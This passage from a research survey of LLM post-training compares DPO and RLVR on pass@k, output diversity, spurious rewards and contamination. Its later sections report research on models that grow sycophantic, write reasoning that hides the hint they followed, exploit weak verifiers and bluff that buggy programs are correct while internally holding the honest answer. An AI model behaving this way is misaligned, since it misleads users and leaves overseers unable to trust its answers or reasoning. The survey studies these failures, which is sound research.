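$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)}+\sum_i e^{\hat r(x,y_i^-)}}$$

With a single rejected answer, this is the ordinary DPO loss. A language model produces the rejected answers by responding to versions of the prompt in which a soft constraint is missing or reversed. In the second stage, the reward is the share of hard constraints that the answer meets. Hong and colleagues report that both stages contribute to the final scores on IFEval, IFBench and a third benchmark.

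*What Broke & Why* recommends the same order for a practical reason. It suggests starting with the cheaper stages and using DPO to establish taste and safety before reinforcement learning pushes hard on completing tasks. The cost argument is sound, but running DPO first doesn't protect what it teaches, since most Olmo 3 models' AlpacaEval scores later fell.

### Why large developers may skip it

Most of the large 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline have no DPO stage. Their survey explains why developers now train specialists and merge them, but not why DPO is missing, so any explanation is partly inference.

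Leading developers have fewer models stronger than their own to learn from. Olmo 3's DPO stage relied on another company's model that was much stronger than the model being trained, and the experiment closest to a leading developer's position gained only 0.4 points. Leading developers can instead distil their own specialist models, which give token-by-token feedback that is more detailed than one comparison between two stored answers.

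A DPO stage also takes work to get right. The wrong preference pairs can make a model worse, and developers have to test several learning rates, data mixtures and dataset sizes. Evaluation alone took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the Olmo 3 team was developing its 7-billion-parameter recipe. A developer with ten specialist models might have to repeat some of this tuning for each one.

Some developers may also skip preference training out of habit. The Olmo 3 team notes that developers have mostly used it to match human tastes, and that most open projects on reasoning models left it out. Few may have tried it to improve maths or code.

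## Do the gains show new ability or better use of old ability?

RLVR mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. In the open models that researchers have tested, it enables few solutions to problems that the starting model couldn't solve in many attempts. DPO on a stronger model's answers might enable more, but there is little evidence for this. Some maths gains in Qwen models need another explanation, because those models also improved when the rewards were random.

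### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one in 50% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 26% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, code and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better at small *k*, but their starting models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. The table follows one GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821.

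| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4.

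On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. An RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR draws on solutions the base model can already write. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, however, scored higher than its base model at every *k*.

The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. With each of six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

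### Do lucky guesses inflate pass@k?

A model can reach a correct answer without sound reasoning. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

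They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on Math500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution's reasoning several times, with some manual checks. The result depends on that judge and on a single pair of Qwen models.

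Wen and colleagues also explain how rewards for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 30% of the time. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.42. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.48 for sound attempts and −0.12 for flawed ones. Training still rewards flawed attempts that happen to reach the right answer, but on average it favours sound reasoning.

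Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems that the base model had answered correctly. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. Their standard was not strict, however. In one AIME solution they print as correct, the base model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

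Lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues found the same reversal on code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

### Where the lost solutions go

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k often falls but argue that the fall hides real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

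They also found that early in training the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance could account for part of this, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of real gains. When the team updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, so the team used a loss that makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. Their final method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no correct rollouts, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On OlympiadBench and Minerva,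 the new method only kept pass@256 at about the base model's level.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is most likely to make a model worse at problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one.

Some of the lost solutions remain within the model's ability. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every solution. During PPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 28.5% at step 275, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

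The model rarely began the other solutions any more. When Zhou and Li gave it only the first number and operation of a chosen solution, it completed that solution 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without help. Blending some of the model's later layers with their weights from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. But at step 275 the model failed to solve 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

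### Does longer training add new problems?

The best-known evidence for new ability comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual. They reported that it could solve problems its starting model could not. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier runs had been too short, and too focused on one subject, for the model to explore. The team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

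Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models. Every starting model already wrote long reasoning traces, so a model could raise its score just by finishing within the token limit more often. If *f* is the share of answers that finish and *a* the accuracy of finished answers, then pass@1 is *f* × *a*, and its change has two parts:

$$\Delta\text{pass@1}=\underbrace{(f_{\mathrm{RL}}-f_{\mathrm{base}})\,a_{\mathrm{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\mathrm{base}}\,(a_{\mathrm{RL}}-a_{\mathrm{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}$$

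Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, and training raises these figures to 90% and 72%. Pass@1 rises by 22.8 percentage points, of which 21.6 come from finishing more answers and 1.2 from getting a larger share of the finished answers right.

Yang calculates a third part of the gain, reach, separately. Reach counts problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse cases. On physics problems, at each model's own training limit, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach was at most 2.1 points on all four physics and maths sets.

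Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the starting model more attempts in 121 of these cases, and it solved the problem in 87. In most of the remaining cases, the difference disappeared when Yang generated new answers or was only in the form of the answer. Only five of the 144 cases were genuine new solutions.

Two of those five came from ProRL v2, but its whole measured gain on physics came from finishing within its 8,000-token limit. The verdict depends partly on the definition of reach, which excludes problems that the starting model never solved and on which it ran out of tokens in some attempts. If Yang had counted those problems as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would have been 6.7 points. Across the 16 models with a known training length, that length had little relation to how many new problems they reliably solved.

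Many base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts, so these older tests leave little room to show new ability. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) presents a harder test, made of problems that common open models with up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve in that many attempts. The original ProRL model also did poorly on it.

Outside the Qwen family, pass@k has sometimes risen. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through RLVR. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The rise in pass@256 means the model solved some problems it had previously missed in 256 attempts, although Bangera and Gupta read the results as proof that it already had the knowledge.

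Zhou and Li tested 7-billion-parameter models on six maths benchmarks. The last column shows how much the first calculation varied across solutions, and higher numbers mean more variety.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 37.9 | 75.4 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 after RLVR | 51.0 | 76.0 | 0.74 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 44.7 | 78.1 | 1.19 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 50.8 | 78.4 | 1.27 |
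| Olmo 3 after RLVR | 61.3 | 82.8 | 1.14 |

Pass@64 stayed flat for Qwen but rose by 4.4 points during Olmo 3's RLVR stage. Answers longer than 16,000 tokens counted as wrong, so some of that rise may come from the model finishing within that limit more often.

The dispute is now narrower than it was in 2025. The evidence consistently shows that most of the gain in pass@1 comes from problems the model could already solve some of the time. Pass@k often falls, but not always. Researchers still disagree about how many new problems RLVR enables models to solve and whether longer or broader training would add many more. None of the tested models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading developers' much larger training runs.

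The two sides also disagree about what counts as new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success rates multiply over the steps of a solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

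### Does DPO add ability?

*Olmo 3* reports that DPO raised pass@k on AIME for values of *k* up to 32, even though the model's output had lower entropy (it was more predictable). This suggests that the model could solve a wider range of problems, but 32 attempts may be too few to tell, since Yue and colleagues often saw the curves cross only when *k* was in the hundreds. In Zhou and Li's tests, DPO raised pass@1 by 6.1 points and pass@64 by only 0.3. Their average includes easier benchmarks with little room for improvement at 64 attempts, so it could hide a gain on AIME.

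A stronger teacher could explain the AIME result. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers, and distillation from a stronger model can raise the whole pass@k curve. Simple copying doesn't explain the result, because further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the model's AIME scores. But DPO may still have taught the model the teacher's methods by contrasting the teacher's answers with a weaker model's. Researchers could test this by measuring pass@k after DPO on pairs whose chosen answers are no better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on such pairs but didn't report pass@k at large *k*.

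### Where answers become more alike

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from maths to story writing. They mainly measured variety by representing each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and averaging the distance between pairs. They also measured the variety of word sequences, how often answers contradicted each other, and the effective number of different answers, from 1 (all the same) to 16 (all unrelated).

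The table gives the change in the main measure at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think model after SFT, so it restored some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because Think imitates only two teachers while Instruct's examples come from more sources. The two branches also differ in starting point and answer format, so the comparison can't isolate the data's effect. Format alone is an unlikely cause, since preventing the Think models from writing a reasoning trace didn't bring the variety back.

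The wording of answers often became more varied even as their meanings became more similar. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still chose Think's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 57% to 64% remained on maths and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every model solved 94% to 97% of problems within 16 attempts. With one attempt, the base model got 56% right and Think got 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's score but only 0.4 points to Think's.

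The study compared only final answers, so models may still vary more in their reasoning traces. It also sampled every model at the same low level of randomness, although the base model's developers recommend a higher one.

### Why random rewards improved Qwen

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, so correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when rewarded for format alone, and even for wrong answers.

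With random rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out. Clipping can prevent this, because its upper limit never stops an already likely token from becoming more likely, while its lower limit does stop such a token from becoming less likely. Training may therefore push the model further towards what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues argue that its answers improved because training made it do this more often. Other researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter. They have also found gains in non-Qwen models, and link these gains to the strength of the starting model.

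Contamination is another possible cause of the gains. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* suggests that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

Prompt and answer format also affect scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) warns that changing the prompt can greatly alter Qwen-Math's score before training, and therefore the apparent gain. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the checker accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, so some of the models' apparent errors were only formatting errors.

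Random rewards can have an effect even when a model hasn't memorised the problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers argue that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce. The effect also depended on the checkpoint, even when two checkpoints were trained on identical answers and rewards.

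Olmo 3's RL-Zero runs are a cleaner test of RLVR because their training problems were decontaminated. *Olmo 3* reports that RL-Zero reached reasonable performance faster than DAPO with much less computation, and improved considerably in a later version that allowed longer answers. So correct rewards can help even without known leaks of test problems into the training data. The gains may still depend on habits from pretraining, which already included some reasoning traces. They also didn't extend to every test. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the RL-Zero models got between 49.8% and 61.0% of GSM8K problems right with one attempt, close to the base model's 56%.

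Olmo 3's other branches have some contamination. Karouzos and colleagues looked for matching 13-word sequences in four of its post-training datasets and found overlaps of 7% to 30% with six of their 15 tasks, including IFEval and two parts of MATH.

### How much of the evidence rests on Qwen

| Maths result | Models tested |
|---|---|
| DAPO's changes raise GRPO's score | Qwen2.5 |
| Groups of two rollouts come close to groups of sixteen | Qwen2.5-Math and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
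| GRPO beats offline DPO in Li's GSM8K test | Qwen 2.5 Instruct |
| Base models overtake RLVR models at large *k* | Mostly Qwen2.5, with one Llama model |
| Online DPO matches GRPO | Llama 3.1 |
| Gains after each stage | Llama 3.1 (in Tülu 3) and Olmo 3 |

The size of Qwen's gains is least certain on MATH and AIME 2024, which both predate the Qwen2.5 models. Gains on AIME 2025 are more credible for those models because the exam took place after their release. Comparing two methods on the same Qwen model reduces this problem, but one method may still do better only because it brings out more of what the model had already learned. A run with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on correct feedback.

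These doubts apply less to the finding that online DPO can match GRPO and to the gains at each stage of Tülu 3, because both come from Llama models. Olmo 3 is only partly independent of Qwen, since Qwen models generated many of its reasoning traces and all the chosen answers in Think's preference data.

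## What else do these stages change in a model's behaviour?

DPO and RLVR can change how readily a model gives in to a user, how it responds to unsafe requests and how often it guesses. Maths and instruction-following scores don't measure these changes, nor do they measure a loss of variety or longer answers. The same stage can have opposite effects on two models, depending mainly on its data and rewards.

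### Giving way to a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures one form of it, which is how often a model that has answered a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong answer after the user objects, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The test uses 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

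Olmo 3 Instruct 7B switched in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. Tülu 3 8B's rate fell over the same stages, from 11.4% to 7.0% and then 5.3%. To find the cause, the researchers trained the Olmo 3 SFT model on different parts of its preference data.

| Preference pairs | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12.5% |
| Judged pairs only | 21.1% |
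| Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% |
| Delta-learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs, which had also given the larger gain on maths. When the researchers trained Tülu 3's SFT model on delta-learning pairs instead of its own judged pairs, the rate rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. Reversing the labels also cut the Olmo model's score on general-knowledge questions from 56% to 39%, so it isn't a remedy.

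Nothing in the preference data obviously teaches a model to give way. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with several turns. The researchers found just 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact, and the model doesn't wrongly back down in any of them. A judge model found that chosen answers agreed with the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour didn't reduce it.

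The proposed explanation is that the student learns the difference between its two teachers. If one model *C* writes every chosen answer and another model *R* writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gives way in 13.6% of cases, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gives way in 0.6%. The reward for giving way is therefore about log(13.6/0.6) = 3.1, and the reward for standing firm is about log(86.4/99.4) = −0.14. DPO therefore favours giving way, even though Qwen3 32B usually stands firm. This also explains how the student could become far more sycophantic than either teacher, much as Geng and colleagues' model wrote 81 headings after learning to prefer three headings to two. Judged pairs have a weaker effect because their chosen answers come from many models, which give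 way at different rates.

Across pairs of teachers from the same family, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Some pairs don't fit this pattern. For example, Qwen3 14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%), but training the student to prefer the 14B model's answers raised its rate to 24.5%, and training it to prefer the 4B model's answers lowered its rate to 6.6%. The gap in ability between the teachers may therefore matter too. The formula also doesn't explain how the tendency passes to the student through data in which users hardly ever object.

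All six other preference losses that the researchers tried, including KTO and SimPO, had the same problem, with rates above 32%. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced a rate of 21.3%, so the contrast with the rejected answers seems to account for more than half of the increase.

The result applies mainly to vague objections. When the user named a specific wrong option, the Olmo model already switched in 97.5% of cases after SFT and in 96.7% after DPO. The model also had to reply with a single letter, so it could not defend its answer or express doubt. The researchers trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

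### Safety scores move both ways

The table gives average scores on tests of how models handle unsafe requests, from Lambert and colleagues and *Olmo 3*. Higher is safer.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

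DPO lowered the safety score of every Tülu 3 model and slightly raised that of both Olmo 3 Think models. One reason may be that the Tülu 3 models started DPO with high scores, because about 12% of their SFT prompts concerned safety or requests that a model should decline. The preference prompts covered the same subjects, so a lack of safety data can't explain the drop during DPO. Likelihood displacement might explain it, since it made Razin and colleagues' model refuse far less often even though they were training it to refuse.

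The largest change was in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, whose average safety score rose by 14.8 points when the team extended its reinforcement learning. The training prompts had no separate group for safety, so the cause is unclear. The average also doesn't show whether the model became better at recognising harmful requests or just more cautious.

### Does the written reasoning reflect how the model reached its answer?

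Reasoning is faithful if it shows how the model arrived at its answer. But a model can write a convincing derivation for an answer it reached another way, such as by following a hint in the prompt, and this would mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to check for problems.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO on two proxies for faithfulness, using Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K. In the first, a language-inference model tests whether the written reasoning logically implies the reference solution. In the second, Gemma 3 27B rates coherence and correctness, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

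| Model size | Implies reference, DPO | Implies reference, GRPO | Judge's rating, DPO | Judge's rating, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 14B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The table leaves out the 3-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy collapsed under both methods. The comparison at 14 billion parameters is the most informative because the two models were almost equally accurate. GRPO still did better on both proxies, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO can make reasoning more faithful.

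The measures don't support that conclusion. Both give a high score to a good solution, whether or not the model used it to find the answer. On the first measure, GRPO's smallest model, which got 25.0% of the problems right, also scores almost the same as its largest. This score may reflect the layout of the answers, since GRPO's reward included points for format. The small test set and the different training data also weaken the comparison. A more direct test would be to plant a misleading hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the answer changes. Other researchers have used this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it could follow a wrong hint without saying so.

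### Guessing instead of abstaining

Rewarding only right answers does not encourage a model to say "I don't know". Suppose its eight answers to a hard problem are one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, the average reward is 0.125. "I don't know" therefore has an advantage of −0.125 before division by the standard deviation, the same as a wrong answer. If all the guesses are wrong, every reward is 0 and the group produces no update.

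Li and colleagues measured the effect on AbstentionBench, a test that includes questions with no answer or with missing information. The F1 scores below combine the share of a model's abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The prompts didn't mention abstaining.

| Model | Starting model | SFT | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
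| Qwen3 14B | 54.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.3 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.3 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 52.6 |

Reinforcement learning on maths lowered the abstention score at every size. The Qwen models lost less than three points and still abstained better than they had before SFT, but the Llama model lost more than it had gained from SFT. A DPO stage helped two of the models and hurt the other two.

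Li and colleagues propose an extra stage before the maths training, in which the model learns to judge which of two solutions is more trustworthy. After this stage, reinforcement learning changed the Qwen models' scores by between −0.5 and +0.6 points, and the Llama model lost 4.9 points instead of 14.9. Training directly on unanswerable questions gave higher F1 scores but made models refuse too often. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained this way had 76.7% accuracy on answerable questions, compared with 85.2% for the model that had learned to compare solutions.

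Developers can also reward a model for abstaining, but the size of the reward matters. If the model has probability *p* of being right, a right answer gets a reward of *r*, and "I don't know" always gets *b*, then answering gets more reward on average when *pr* > *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule on grade-school maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got about 70% of its answers right. When the reward for abstaining was less than 70% of the reward for a right answer, no run ended with the model refusing most problems. When it was high enough, the model answered at most a fifth of them. An update on one problem also changes how likely the model is to answer others, so rewarding abstention can make it abstain on almost every problem, rather than only on those it is likely to get wrong.

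Other experiments produced a more gradual trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained on questions already labelled as answerable or not. On the unanswerable ones, their reward required the model to abstain and identify the missing information. Their 3-billion-parameter model improved at both and still performed well on answerable questions. This approach depends on knowing in advance which questions have no answer, which is harder for everyday requests.

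### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier can only reward what it checks. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct and the verifier wrongly accepts another 5%. If training lowers the share of correct answers to 35% and raises the share wrongly accepted to 25%, the average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.60 even though the model has got worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which this happens. The one-word replies that satisfied a constraint but ignored the request are an example.

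In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find the rule that separates them. A correct rule might be that trains with a red car go east. A weak verifier checks only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking the answer, so it still accepts a correct rule but rejects a list that uses the old names.

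An experiment tested whether the verifier causes the behaviour by training two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, taken after DPO, for about 500 steps of reinforcement learning. One copy was rewarded by the weak verifier and the other by the strict one. When the weak verifier supplied the reward, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the strict verifier's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, there was almost no gap. This is good evidence that training with a weak verifier can teach a model a shortcut, although there was only one run with each verifier.

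Helff and colleagues' tests of released models are less conclusive. In 1,000 puzzles, Olmo 3 Think 32B never used the shortcut, while the version with longer reinforcement learning used it 13 times. GPT-5 used it 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR used it. They describe the behaviour as specific to RLVR, but two of the Olmo 3 models had gone through RLVR and never showed it. The training method of the GPT models is presumed.

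Researchers disagree about how serious verifier errors are. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that RLVR tolerates such errors and any cheating comes from the base model, and another that training amplifies the cheating. The type of error may explain much of the disagreement, because a model can learn to exploit a verifier that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, but not one that makes random mistakes.

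Tests can show that a program has a bug, but they can't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models a reward *b* for calling a program correct, without checking the claim, and a reward *r* for calling it buggy if they supplied an input that exposed the bug. On a buggy program, a model could bluff by calling it correct and always earn *b*, or try to expose the bug and earn *r* with probability *p*. Whether *pr* exceeded *b* largely predicted whether the model would bluff. Raising *r* prevented bluffing, but when *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

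In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. After the model had learned to bluff, the classifier could still predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. The model had kept the information it needed to answer honestly, but it had learned from the reward to give a different answer.
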